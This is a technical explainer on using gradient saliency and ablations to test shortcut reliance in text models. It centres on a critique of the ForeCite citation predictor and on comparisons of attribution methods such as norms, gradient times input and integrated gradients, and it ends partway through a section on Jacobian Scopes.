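# Gradient saliency as a test of shortcut reliance in text models

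## Shortcuts, surrogate features and the idea of checking them with gradients

Gradient saliency scores each part of a neural network's input by how strongly the network's output responds to a small change in that part. The method comes from computer vision, where it produces heatmaps over the pixels of an image. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied it to text, where it produces a score for every word. It is one of the attribution methods, which score each part of an input for its share in the output. Developers use such scores mostly for debugging. If a classifier does well on its test set for a bad reason, they hope the scores will show what that reason is.

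Researchers now also hope to use gradients to find shortcuts in models that read whole scientific papers. In *ForeCite*, Hull and Bihlo (2025) trained language models to predict a paper's citation rate from its full text. The highest saliency scores fell on titles and abstracts, and Hull and Bihlo raised the possibility that the models relied too heavily on these sections. Judging that inference requires knowing what a gradient measures and what makes something a shortcut.

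### From text to one number, and back

A text model first splits its input into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and looks up a vector of numbers for each token, called its embedding. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) describes the next steps in a transformer, the standard design of current language models. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between token positions, a small network processes each position further, and both add their results to the existing vectors. After the last layer, a classifier can keep only the vector at the last position. A "linear head" multiplies each entry of that vector by a weight and adds up the products to get a single number. That number might express how favourable a film review is or how often others will cite a scientific paper.

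The source of the model's output cannot be traced from its value alone. The gradient gives the rate at which the output would rise or fall if a single entry of an embedding moved slightly. One backward pass through the network computes this rate for every entry of every embedding, which is much of the method's appeal.

Take a toy model that reads two-token reviews and uses two numbers per embedding. The review is "dull 3", where 3 is the mark out of ten. The embedding of "dull" is (0.5, −1.0), that of "3" is (2.0, 1.0), and the model computes

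output = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−1.0) − 1.5 × 2.0 + 2.0 × 1.0 = −1.0

where a negative number means a bad review. Raise the last entry of "3" from 1.00 to 1.01 and the output climbs by 0.02. Raise the last entry of "dull" by the same amount and the output climbs by 0.001. The gradient collects these slopes: (0.2, 0.1) for "dull" and (−1.5, 2.0) for "3". One common way to get a single score per token is to add up the sizes of its slopes and ignore the signs, which gives 0.3 for "dull" and 3.5 for "3". On this measure the mark out of ten matters almost twelve times as much as the adjective.

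In the toy model, the slopes are the model's weights, so they are the same for every review. A real network is highly non-linear, so Li and colleagues treat the gradient as a linear approximation, and the slopes hold only near the input where they were computed. A small step from that input also doesn't lead to another word. For example, nudging the vector for "3" by 0.01 doesn't produce the vector for "4" or for anything else a reviewer could type. *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) gives the usual reading, that high scores mark the words that need to change least to change the output most. This reading is fair as long as "change" is understood to mean shifting a vector, not editing a sentence.

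### Shortcuts, and film reviews that state their own verdict

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as those of the real world. A shortcut fits the training data and works on fresh data of the same kind, but fails when the data change in some systematic way, whereas the intended rule still works. In their demonstration, a network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The training stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, and the network learned to classify them by location. An ordinary test set has the same arrangement, so it can't expose the shortcut.

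They remark that the intended rule depends on the observer, because the training pictures fit "sort by corner" exactly as well as "sort by shape". Newer and larger models have the same problem. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that large language models can exploit correlations in their training data that may not hold at test time.

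The standard text example comes from IMDB film reviews, which researchers use to train classifiers that label a review positive or negative. Some reviewers end with a rating such as 7/10. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, built a program that searches for a small, fluent edit that reverses a classifier's prediction. Their classifier labelled 95.9% of test reviews correctly. In one review full of praise, changing only 7/10 to 4/10 switched the prediction from positive to negative. They then examined 902 reviews for which a tiny edit had been enough. Ratings were among the tokens the program changed far more often than their frequency would predict. When the target prediction was negative, the program removed high ratings and inserted low ones.

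Ross and colleagues concluded, cautiously, that the classifier "may ignore" the content of a review when it contains a score. The claim has hardened since. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, write that such classifiers learn to largely ignore the review text once a pattern like "3 out of 10" is present. The measurements in Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, support something weaker. They took 100 test reviews, all containing a mark, and a classifier based on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Deleting the mark reversed 9% of the verdicts. Replacing it with ten minus the original mark reversed 34%, and giving every positive review a 1 and every negative review a 10 reversed 38%. So the mark matters a good deal. But in the other 62% of cases the classifier kept its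 verdict in the face of a mark that flatly contradicted the review, and a classifier that ignored the text could not have done that. (Ross and colleagues used a different model and more training data, so theirs may have been the more extreme case.)

It's also debatable whether reading the mark is a shortcut. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to reverse the sentiment of reviews without making unnecessary changes. Their edits included changing "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10", so they treated the mark as part of the review's content. Pezeshkpour and colleagues count it as an artifact only on the assumption that the task is to infer sentiment from free text that does not state the answer. A model that reads the mark is fine for someone who only wants to sort IMDB reviews, but not for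 someone who wants the same classifier to work on reviews without marks.

### Surrogate features

A shortcut is a rule a model follows that relies on a surrogate feature. A surrogate feature is an input feature that predicts the label because it tends to occur with the property of interest, without being that property. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal marker on the scan, and the hospital predicted pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

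Kaushik and colleagues propose a causal test for such features, which is to change the feature and check whether the label still applies. Moving the metal marker, for example, doesn't change the patient's lungs, so the label still applies. Even rare surrogates can do damage. Eshuijs and colleagues put one actor's name into positive reviews and another's into negative ones. With names in 1% of the training reviews, GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, misclassified every test review that contained the actor associated with the opposite label.

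Titles and abstracts, which Hull and Bihlo call "convenient surrogates", are plausible surrogates for a study's quality. They are short and similar in form across papers, so a pattern learned on one carries over easily to the next. They come first in the paper, and they summarise the rest, so whatever in the body predicts citations has probably left some trace in the abstract.

Changing a paper's title without changing the research could well change its citation count, because other researchers find papers by their titles and often can't read past the abstract without paying. By the causal test, then, the abstract may be part of the cause of citations, even though it is only a surrogate for the quality of the research. A citation predictor that relies on abstracts is taking a shortcut only if we hoped it would assess the research.

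Finding a surrogate in the data doesn't show that a given model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested this on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They found ten surface patterns that went with a particular label in the training data, then edited each pattern out of examples while preserving the relation between the sentences. BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, which has the same basic design and more training, depended on six. One pattern had no confirmed effect on either model, even though its odds ratio in the data was 10. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that attribution scores can be faithful to either the model or the data, and that the right choice depends on the application. Shortcut detection requires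 scores that are faithful to the model.

### Sensitivity, reliance, necessity, understanding

Someone who says that a model "focuses on the abstract" may mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

The most modest is sensitivity: small shifts in the abstract's embeddings move the output more than small shifts elsewhere. The gradient measures exactly this.

Reliance is the extent to which a given trained model's output depends on the abstract across the differences that real papers show. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a measure of it. Scramble a feature, so that each example carries the value from some other example, and compare the model's average error, or loss, before and after:

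model reliance = loss with the feature scrambled ÷ loss with the feature intact

A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. A model can be highly sensitive to a feature without relying on it in this sense. Suppose every paper in a collection has the heading "Abstract". The output might change sharply with small changes to that token's embedding, but scrambling would only swap the heading for an identical one.

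Li and colleagues found the opposite. They gave a simple recurrent network the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". Saliency was concentrated on the second clause, with almost none on the first. Yet the network classified the whole sentence as very negative and confidently labelled the second clause alone as positive. It must have relied on "I hate the movie", the words with the low scores. To support a claim that a model relies on a piece of text, someone therefore has to make a change of realistic size, by deleting, swapping or rewriting that text, and run the same trained model again.

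The abstract is necessary for the task if no model can do well without it. Fisher and colleagues approach necessity by considering every model in some class whose loss lies within a small margin of a reference model's, and finding the lowest and highest model reliance in that set. If even the lowest is well above 1, every good model in the class needs the feature. They left computing this range for neural networks as an open problem, so in practice researchers train a new model without the abstract and see how it does. If the new model matches the old one, the abstract was dispensable, but if it does worse, the result is ambiguous, because the abstract may have been necessary or the training may just have gone badly. The new model's score also doesn't measure what the old model relied on.

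Understanding is usually what people care about, and it is the hardest of these to establish. Geirhos and colleagues warn against crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its performance just as well. A model that relies on the body of a paper may still not understand it, since it might be counting references or picking up the vocabulary of a fashionable subfield. The nearest testable question is whether the output changes when the content changes and everything else stays fixed. Kaushik and colleagues ran a test of this kind with edited film reviews. A recurrent network that classified 79.3% of the original reviews correctly got 55.7% of the edited ones right, which is only slightly better than chance, while BERT's accuracy fell less.

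### From heatmap to verdict

The argument that a model takes a shortcut through titles and abstracts runs in this order:

1. Compute a gradient score for every token in a paper.
2. Combine the token scores into one score per section. A title has a dozen tokens and a body has thousands, so adding and averaging can rank the sections differently.
3. If a likely surrogate comes out on top, suspect a shortcut. This is where the argument moves from sensitivity to reliance, and the gradient alone doesn't license the move.
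4. Remove the section and measure the change. Removing it from the input of the trained model bears on reliance, and retraining without it bears on necessity.
5. Reach a verdict, which also takes a statement of what the model was supposed to do and some test of whether it responds to content.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues recommend a similar procedure, which uses attribution to find a candidate shortcut and then manipulates that feature to test it. The first step worked fairly well on the film reviews. Plain gradients placed a number from 1 to 10 among the five highest-scoring tokens in 64% of the test reviews, against 1.7% for random scores. But a rating takes up only one or two tokens, and anyone would recognise it as suspicious in a heatmap. An abstract is harder to judge this way because it is a couple of hundred words about the research, and a model that worked exactly as its developers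 wanted could also be expected to rely on it.

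## A citation predictor whose gradients pointed to titles and abstracts

Hull and Bihlo released ForeCite as a preprint in May 2025, and no revised version or published successor seems to have appeared by December 2026. Earlier citation predictors mostly used outside information such as author profiles and citation networks, and those built on language models usually took only short fragments of each paper as input.

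### From a paper to a predicted citation rate

Hull and Bihlo queried the publisher Elsevier for articles matching seven biomedical keywords in each month from January 2000 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, corrupted files, outliers, restricted-access articles, and articles not in English, which left more than 900,000 papers. A script converted each paper to plain text with its headings and captions in place. It also kept available metadata, such as the journal's name, so the models' input included more than the research itself.

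The model predicts a paper's average monthly citation rate, which is its citations up to December 2024 divided by its age in months. A ten-year-old paper with 60 citations has a rate of 0.5. A three-month-old paper with one citation has a rate of 0.33, and a second citation would double it, so the target is much noisier for young papers. Because a few papers collect a large share of all citations, Hull and Bihlo took the logarithm of the rate, then rescaled it using the mean and standard deviation of the training papers.

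Hull and Bihlo used ordinary pretrained language models with a linear head on the final hidden state. They first trained the head alone while keeping the language model fixed, then trained both together through QLoRA, which stores the model's weights in compressed form and trains a small set of added weights. They used five models, from about 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and five fractions of the corpus, from 1% to 16%, and ran each of the 25 combinations once. They held out a tenth of the papers for testing.

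The best result came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B with 16% of the corpus, about 144,000 papers. Its predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.826 with the true rates. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so a value of 1 would mean the model put the test papers in exactly the right order. The Pearson correlation (r) was 0.844.

Hull and Bihlo describe this as a 27-point improvement on the state of the art. Other researchers had measured the earlier score, 0.556, on different papers, using a 2019 model that also took peer reviews as input. More recent forecasts have also scored lower than ForeCite's. The best forecasts in *PreScience* (2026) reach 0.53 for citations over twelve months. *MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026) reaches 0.62 for citations over five years, using only the title, abstract and publication date.

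Those tasks are probably harder. Li and Jacobson tested their model on papers from after the training period, whereas ForeCite's main test papers are a random sample from the same years as its training papers. They also counted citations over each paper's first five years. ForeCite's target mixes papers of all ages, so a model might improve its predictions just by inferring a paper's age.

### Where the gradients pointed

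Hull and Bihlo computed the gradient of the predicted rate with respect to the token embeddings. Title and abstract tokens scored highest on average, and general body text had minimal weight.

They also report that stock phrases such as "In this article we" had negative scores, while words that announce new information, such as "additionally" and "moreover", often had weaker positive scores. Only the most prominent authors' names mattered consistently, and the scores for journal names and publication dates followed no consistent pattern. Because these scores are gradients, they don't show that deleting "In this article we" would raise the prediction.

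The saliency results take up one paragraph and one heatmap, and Hull and Bihlo leave out a good deal that a reader would need in order to check them:

- **The number of papers.** They computed gradients for "a number of samples" and give no averages for the sections. The heatmap covers only the abstract of a review of multiple sclerosis drugs, so there is no body text to compare it with.
- **The sign of the scores.** Li and colleagues, whom they cite for the method, use the absolute value of each slope, which can't be negative. The ForeCite heatmap has red tokens that lower the prediction and green tokens that raise it. Some further step must have turned each token's long list of slopes into one signed number, but Hull and Bihlo write only that they "accumulated" the gradients.
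- **The section averages.** If they averaged signed scores, positive and negative tokens would cancel. Four body tokens with scores of 3, −3, 2 and −2 average zero, although every one of them affects the output. "Minimal weight" could then mean that the body has little influence or that its influences point in different directions.
- **The models.** The heatmap comes from Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with 1.24 billion parameters. Hull and Bihlo suspect that more "intelligent" models will begin to use the main text, but they don't compare the saliency of the small and large models they had already trained.
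- **Long papers.** Each model kept its original limit on input length. Hull and Bihlo don't explain what they did with papers that exceeded it. If they cut off the end, part of the body never reached the model.

They promised to release their code on publication, and the code would probably settle most of these points. It wouldn't explain why titles and abstracts scored high, since both come at the start of a paper and a token's position can raise its gradient whatever the token is.

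### Removing the title, then the abstract

Besides computing gradients, Hull and Bihlo removed all title tokens in one experiment and all abstract tokens in another, using Llama-3.2-1B with 16% of the corpus. The correlation was 0.787 with the full text, 0.782 without titles and 0.777 without abstracts.

No experiment removed the title and abstract together. A title usually names the topic that the abstract describes, so either one could make up for the loss of the other. The paper's discussion reports that training without "titles/abstracts" lowers performance by less than 0.02, which is easy to misread as the result of removing both.

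The kind of ablation is also unclear. The discussion refers to "training without" these sections, which suggests new models that never saw them. The appendix mentions only that the tokens were "removed", which could also mean deleting them from the existing model's input. The drop of 0.010 would be evidence about whether the sections are necessary if new models were trained, but about whether the existing model relied on them if only its input was changed.

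Hull and Bihlo interpret their results differently in different parts of the preprint. The opening summary mentions "a potentially undue reliance" on titles and abstracts. In the discussion, they find the saliency result unsurprising because paywalls and downloads often stand between researchers and the rest of a paper. They take the small drops to mean that these sections are "convenient surrogates rather than strictly necessary features", so they are hopeful that the models can use "the content of the research itself" to predict citations and are not merely reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the objective. In the conclusion, they treat the gradients and ablations together as evidence of "heavy reliance" on "convenient shortcuts".

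These readings are compatible if the ablated models were newly trained. A model could rely heavily on the abstract when trained with it, yet learn to predict nearly as well when trained without it. But the ablation would then support only the claim that a model can learn to manage without the abstract, and the evidence for heavy reliance would still be the gradient. If Hull and Bihlo instead deleted the abstract from the original model's input, a drop of 0.010 counts against heavy reliance on the abstract, at least when the title is present.

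Neither version of the experiment is enough to justify the hope about research content. A model without an abstract still has the introduction, conclusion, captions and journal name, so it might predict citations from the topic and venue alone.

The paywall explanation also has a problem, because Hull and Bihlo had filtered out restricted-access articles. If "restricted-access" means paywalled, anyone could read the papers in their corpus in full. Researchers may still decide what to cite by reading only the abstract, but for these papers a paywall wouldn't be the reason.

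To correct the reliance they suspect, Hull and Bihlo propose randomly dropping whole sections during training, so that the model can't always use the abstract and has to learn from weaker signals elsewhere. They didn't try this.

### How much a drop of 0.005 can bear

A correlation measured on a finite set of papers would come out slightly different on another set. *A Brief Note on the Standard Error of the Pearson Correlation* gives a simple formula for the typical size of that difference, where N is the number of test papers:

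standard error = (1 − r²) ÷ √(N − 3)

If Hull and Bihlo held out a tenth of the 144,000 papers, N is about 14,400. With r = 0.787, the formula gives 0.38 ÷ 120, or about 0.003.

Comparing two models combines two such errors, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.0045 if the models were tested on different papers. The drop of 0.005 without titles is then 1.1 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The drop of 0.010 without abstracts is 2.2 standard errors, just past the usual threshold of about two.

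If both models were tested on the same papers, much of the sampling error cancels out and smaller drops become detectable. García-Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, compares ten tests for this situation. All of them require the correlation between the two models' predictions, which Hull and Bihlo don't report. Under the Dunn–Clark test, one of the ten, the title drop would be 1.7 standard errors if the predictions correlated at 0.8, and 3.1 if they correlated at 0.95.

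Hull and Bihlo seem to have used different test sets across their 25 main runs. For each run, they report the mean squared error and R², the share of the variance in citation rates that the model explains. Dividing the error by 1 − R² gives the variance of the true rates in the test set, which would be the same for every model if all had been tested on the same papers. For the models trained on 1% of the corpus, this variance ranges from 1.49 to 1.65. If the test sets also differed in the ablations, the weaker comparison applies.

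The rescaling gives the training papers a variance of 1, and a random test set of this size should come out very close to that. But the same calculation gives a test variance of 1.55 for Llama-3.2-1B with 16% of the corpus. The test papers apparently varied more in their citation rates than the training papers did, and Hull and Bihlo don't explain why. Correlations tend to be higher on more varied samples, so the headline scores may be somewhat inflated.

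None of this accounts for variation between training runs. Two runs with the same data and settings differ in their random seed, which determines details such as the starting values of the added weights and the order of the examples. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a language model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The three versions scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on their benchmark. They estimate that the variation from training was roughly twice the sampling error from using 1,000 test questions. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.22 across five seeds on one standard language task, or a standard deviation of just over four percentage points.

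Those tasks are unlike citation prediction, and ForeCite may well be more stable. But Hull and Bihlo ran each experiment once, so we don't know how much ForeCite's results vary with the random seed. If r varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.005, two models that differed only in their seeds would typically be about 0.007 apart. Retraining once without titles then couldn't show that r had dropped by 0.005, or rule out a drop two or three times as large.

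The figures do support the claim that removing either section alone reduces performance only slightly. Whether the reduction is "relatively negligible", as Hull and Bihlo put it, depends on the comparison. Llama-3.2-1B also scored 0.777 with full text when it had only 8% of the corpus. Taking the single runs at face value, removing the abstract therefore reduced performance about as much as removing half the data.

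### Performance on later papers

Hull and Bihlo also tested how well a model trained on older papers predicts citations for newer ones. They trained Bloom-560m, an open model from 2022, on papers published before 2023. The test papers came out after the model, so they can't have been in its original training data.

For papers from January 2023, the correlation (r) was 0.713, close to the same model's 0.721 on a random test set. It fell to 0.631 after the first month and to 0.511 by April 2025. Each figure covers all papers from January 2023 up to that point, so the correlation for the newest papers alone was probably lower.

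The January figure reduces the earlier concern about age. Those papers were all published in the same month, so a model couldn't have reached 0.713 by telling older papers from newer ones.

Hull and Bihlo take the decline as a reason to keep retraining such models as new papers come out. That makes sense if the topics and habits that attract citations are changing. But the target also gets noisier as the papers get younger. Cao, Flicke and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4Impact*, built a dataset of two million papers with citation counts for each of the first five months after publication, and about 90% of those monthly targets were zero. A paper from April 2025 had only weeks to collect citations before Hull and Bihlo posted their preprint. (They don't explain where the counts for 2025 papers came from, given that their corpus ends in December 2024.)

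Cao and colleagues also predicted citations over fixed periods of one to five years, so every paper had the same time to collect them. Their model's average error rose by 11% on papers from after the training period. Their model and measure differ from ForeCite's, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that noisy targets account for part of ForeCite's decline. Changing research habits are an especially poor explanation for the drop from 0.713 to 0.631, because it happened in one month. Hull and Bihlo don't report how many papers each month contained, so that drop could also reflect an unusual first month.

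They conclude more broadly that their models "are not memorizing content". The experiment supports this for Bloom-560m, but the best scores come from newer models, which may have been trained on some of the test papers or on discussions of them. *LLM-Metrics* (Shen, Zhao and Zhu, 2026), which counts ForeCite among the strong predictors, tested whether such memory is related to citation counts. It quizzed 17 language models on the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer science papers. Papers that the models remembered better tended to have more citations, but the Spearman correlation was only 0.15. Such memory could make a recognisable title more predictive, though probably not by much.

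Hull and Bihlo didn't compute gradients or remove sections in the test on later papers, so their results don't show whether relying on titles and abstracts caused the decline. They could check by training two models on papers from before 2023, one with abstracts and one without, and testing both on later papers. If the abstract offers a shortcut that stops working as fields change, the model without abstracts should lose less of its accuracy.

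## How gradient saliency is computed, from token to section

To repeat Hull and Bihlo's saliency computation, a programmer would have to decide which output to differentiate, how to turn each token's gradient into one number, and how to combine those numbers into a score for each section. The last decision alone can determine whether the title, the abstract or the body scores highest.

### The forward and backward pass

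The forward pass runs a paper through the trained model and stores the intermediate results. In a model built like ForeCite it ends with the linear head,

F = w · h + b

where h is the final hidden state, w the head's weights and b a constant.

The backward pass starts from F and computes how it depends on each earlier value in the network. The gradient of F with respect to h is w. Each earlier layer has a Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each of the layer's outputs changes with each of its inputs. The chain rule multiplies w and these Jacobians together. Where a token influences F by several routes, such as different attention heads, the chain rule adds their contributions.

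The pass stops at the embeddings, since tokens can't change by small amounts, and leaves one vector for every token in the paper,

g = ∂F/∂e

where e is the token's embedding and g has as many entries as e.

A backward pass starts from a single number. ForeCite's only output is the rescaled logarithm of the citation rate, but a researcher could convert it back into citations per month and differentiate that instead. The conversion would multiply all the slopes within a paper by the same factor, so the tokens would keep their order. But the factor is proportional to the predicted rate. If two papers had equal slopes on the logarithmic scale and predicted rates of 2 and 0.2 citations per month, the first paper's slopes would become ten times as large as the second's. Papers with high predicted rates would then dominate any average over papers.

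### From a vector to a single score

Li and colleagues mostly avoided reducing the vectors. Their heatmaps for sentiment have a row for each word and a cell for each of the 60 entries in its embedding, with the absolute value of the slope as the colour. That is impractical for a whole paper. As *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) points out, gradient methods produce a score for each entry of an embedding while most users want a score for each word, so somebody has to choose a rule for combining them. Four rules are common. For a token with slopes g₁ to g_d and embedding entries e₁ to e_d, they are:

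L1 norm = |g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|

L2 norm = √(g₁² + g₂² + … + g_d²)

mean = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_d) ÷ d

gradient times input = g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + g_d e_d

The L1 and L2 norms measure sensitivity and are never negative. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Jacobian Scopes* that the L2 norm gives the largest change in the output that a small nudge of fixed length can cause in any direction. The L1 norm does the same for a small nudge that can move every entry by up to a fixed amount.

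The mean of the gradient's entries keeps the sign and is proportional to the change in the output when every entry of the embedding rises by the same small amount. Raising every entry equally doesn't correspond to "more" of a word, so it's hard to interpret a positive or negative mean.

The sign of gradient times input is easier to interpret. The score estimates how much the token adds to the output compared with an embedding of all zeros, assuming the slopes stay constant between the two. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) state this comparison with zero explicitly in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. They consider the lack of a comparison in plain gradients a limitation, because those scores describe the output only at one point.

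The toy review "dull 3" shows how much the rules' results can differ. The embedding of "dull" was (0.5, −1.0) with slopes (0.2, 0.1), and the embedding of "3" was (2.0, 1.0) with slopes (−1.5, 2.0).

| Rule | "dull" | "3" |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 0.30 | 3.50 |
| L2 norm | 0.22 | 2.50 |
| Mean | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Gradient times input | 0.00 | −1.00 |

Under either norm, "3" scores more than eleven times as high as "dull". Under the mean, it scores less than twice as high because its two large slopes nearly cancel. The mean also gives "3" a positive score, even though "3" accounts for the entire negative prediction. Only gradient times input correctly attributes that prediction to "3". Because this toy model is linear, the gradient-times-input scores add up to its output of −1.0.

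This matters for reading the ForeCite heatmap. If Hull and Bihlo "accumulated" the gradients by adding up the slopes, their scores rank tokens exactly as the mean does. The colours then don't tell us which tokens raised or lowered the prediction, as the positive score for "3" shows. With gradient times input they would, approximately. (The mean also did far worse than the norms when Bastings and colleagues tested both on shortcuts planted in BERT's training data.)

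Some researchers also normalize the scores. *Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models* (2021) divides each word's L1 norm by the total for the text, so that the scores sum to 1. This makes it easy to compare words within one sentence, but it distorts comparisons across papers of different lengths, because a token in a paper of 12,000 tokens will on average get half the score of a token in a paper of 6,000.

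### Saturation

All four rules depend on the slopes at the input, and a slope can be zero for a feature that matters. Take the function

F(a, b) = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

and suppose that a is 1 if a paper's title names a fashionable drug and 0 if it doesn't, and that b records the same for the abstract. F is 1 if either section names the drug and 0 if neither does.

When a paper names the drug in both sections, the slope for a is 1 − b = 0 and the slope for b is 1 − a = 0, so both inputs score zero under all four rules. Yet F depends only on the drug's name. Removing the name from both sections lowers F from 1 to 0, but removing it from just one has no effect, since F(0, 1) and F(1, 0) are both 1.

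Shrikumar and colleagues made the same point with a small network whose output stops rising once its two inputs add up to 1. This levelling-off is usually called saturation, and in real networks it is often partial. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of 1 − e^(−5x). Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so both the gradient and gradient times input make x look almost irrelevant there.

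Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to deal with this. Their method requires a baseline input e′ that stands for the absence of information. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the slopes along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled. For entry j of an embedding,

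IGⱼ = (eⱼ − e′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(e′ + α(e − e′))/∂eⱼ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. A token's score is the sum over its entries, and it can be positive or negative.

In the drug example, with a baseline of a = b = 0, both inputs equal α along the path. The slope for a is 1 − α, which falls steadily from 1 to 0 and averages 0.5. The same is true for b, so each input gets a score of 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, the difference between F(1, 1) and F(0, 0).

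Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, a property called completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues that completeness is what makes the size and sign of the scores meaningful. An integrated gradient of 0.02 represents 0.02 units of the prediction, whereas an L2 norm of 0.02 can only be judged large or small by comparing it with other norms.

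The scores of 0.5 divide credit between the inputs. They don't measure the effect of removing an input, which is zero for either one alone. A path that raised a to 1 before changing b would give a all the credit. Choosing the straight line is a reasonable convention, which Sundararajan and colleagues prefer because it is the only path that always gives equal scores to two interchangeable inputs with equal values.

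### Baselines and steps

A computer can't evaluate the integral in integrated gradients exactly, so it averages the slopes at a number of points, each of which requires another forward and backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct difference, though a translation model needed between 100 and 1,000. They recommend checking the total and adding points if it is off.

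For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" suggests a baseline of all-zero embeddings. The paper acknowledges that no real text has such embeddings, but argues that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero represents the limit of unimportance. It also advises checking that the model's output at the baseline is close to zero, so that the scores add up to approximately the model's output for the text.

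This check would be informative for a citation predictor such as ForeCite, whose scale sets zero at the average of the training papers. Suppose the model predicted 1.0 for a paper and 0.8 for the all-zero input. The saliency scores would then account for only the 0.2 difference. If 60% of that difference came from the abstract, the abstract would account for 0.12 of the predicted 1.0, not 0.6.

Completeness can also fail in practice. Many newer language models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. As the input moves along the path, the choice of sub-networks can switch abruptly, causing a jump in the output that the gradients miss. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) measured the resulting gap in OLMoE-1B-7B. With 200 points along the path, the scores missed the correct total by a median of 47% of the change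 in output. When Nguyen held the choice of sub-networks fixed, the median fell to 17%. The rankings were still useful, since deleting tokens in the order of their scores beat deleting them in random order for 91% of the predictions. A poor total therefore doesn't necessarily mean a poor ranking, but it undermines any claim about percentages.

### One token, four verdicts

Bastings and colleagues show how much the choice of method can matter by applying four methods to a BERT classifier's prediction for one sentence from a film review. The L2 norm gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence. Gradient times input gave it the lowest, and so did LIME, which masks random subsets of the words and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. Integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier had learned to associate certain names with a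 verdict could find evidence for or against that suspicion, depending on the method they used.

The four measures can rank tokens differently without any of them being wrong. The L2 norm ignores direction, while the other three are signed, so a token that pushes strongly against the predicted label can rank first under the L2 norm and last under gradient times input. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that such disagreement means little until the researcher has checked that the methods explain the same output, use the same units of text and share a baseline.

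The choice between logit and probability affects some methods and not others. A logit is the raw number that a classifier computes for a label, before a final function squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1. For a classifier with two labels,

∂p/∂e = p(1 − p) × ∂(logit)/∂e

so switching from the logit to the probability p multiplies every token's slopes by the same factor. The ranking under the norms, the mean or gradient times input can't change. Integrated gradients average slopes from many points, and the factor differs between them. It is 0.25 where the classifier is undecided and about 0.01 where it is 99% sure, so probabilities give the undecided stretch of the path far more weight. This probably explains why Bastings and colleagues found that the choice made a difference only for integrated gradients.

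The choice of output quantity can change token rankings substantially. Nguyen computed integrated gradients for the words that a language model generated in answer to 120 questions, starting in turn from the logit, the probability and the log-probability. The average Spearman correlation between the rankings of the prompt's tokens was 0.62 for logit and probability, 0.57 for logit and log-probability, and only 0.47 for probability and log-probability, even though each of these last two is a simple function of the other.

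The choice of baseline can distort attributions at least as much. Sarpong and Commey describe research in which integrated gradients gave most features opposite signs when computed from an all-zero baseline and from an average input, for the same model and input. They attribute this to the different comparisons the two baselines make, not to a failure of the method. It becomes a failure when a researcher doesn't report the baseline.

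### Jacobian Scopes and HETA

Two methods from 2026 try to improve on first-order gradients for models that generate text. Liu and colleagues start from the observation that such a model predicts a whole distribution over possible next words, while earlier gradient methods explain a single number. For each token they compute

influence = L2 norm of (v · J)

where J is the Jacobian from the token's embedding to the final hidden state, and v is a direction in the space of hidden states. Their three "Scopes" differ only in v:

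- Semantic Scope uses the weights that produce the logit of one chosen word, so it is identical to the L2 norm of that logit's gradient.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small shift of the hidden state changes the whole distribution most.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of the hidden state itself. Lengthening the hidden state makes the distribution more sharply peaked, so these scores show which tokens affect the model's confidence.

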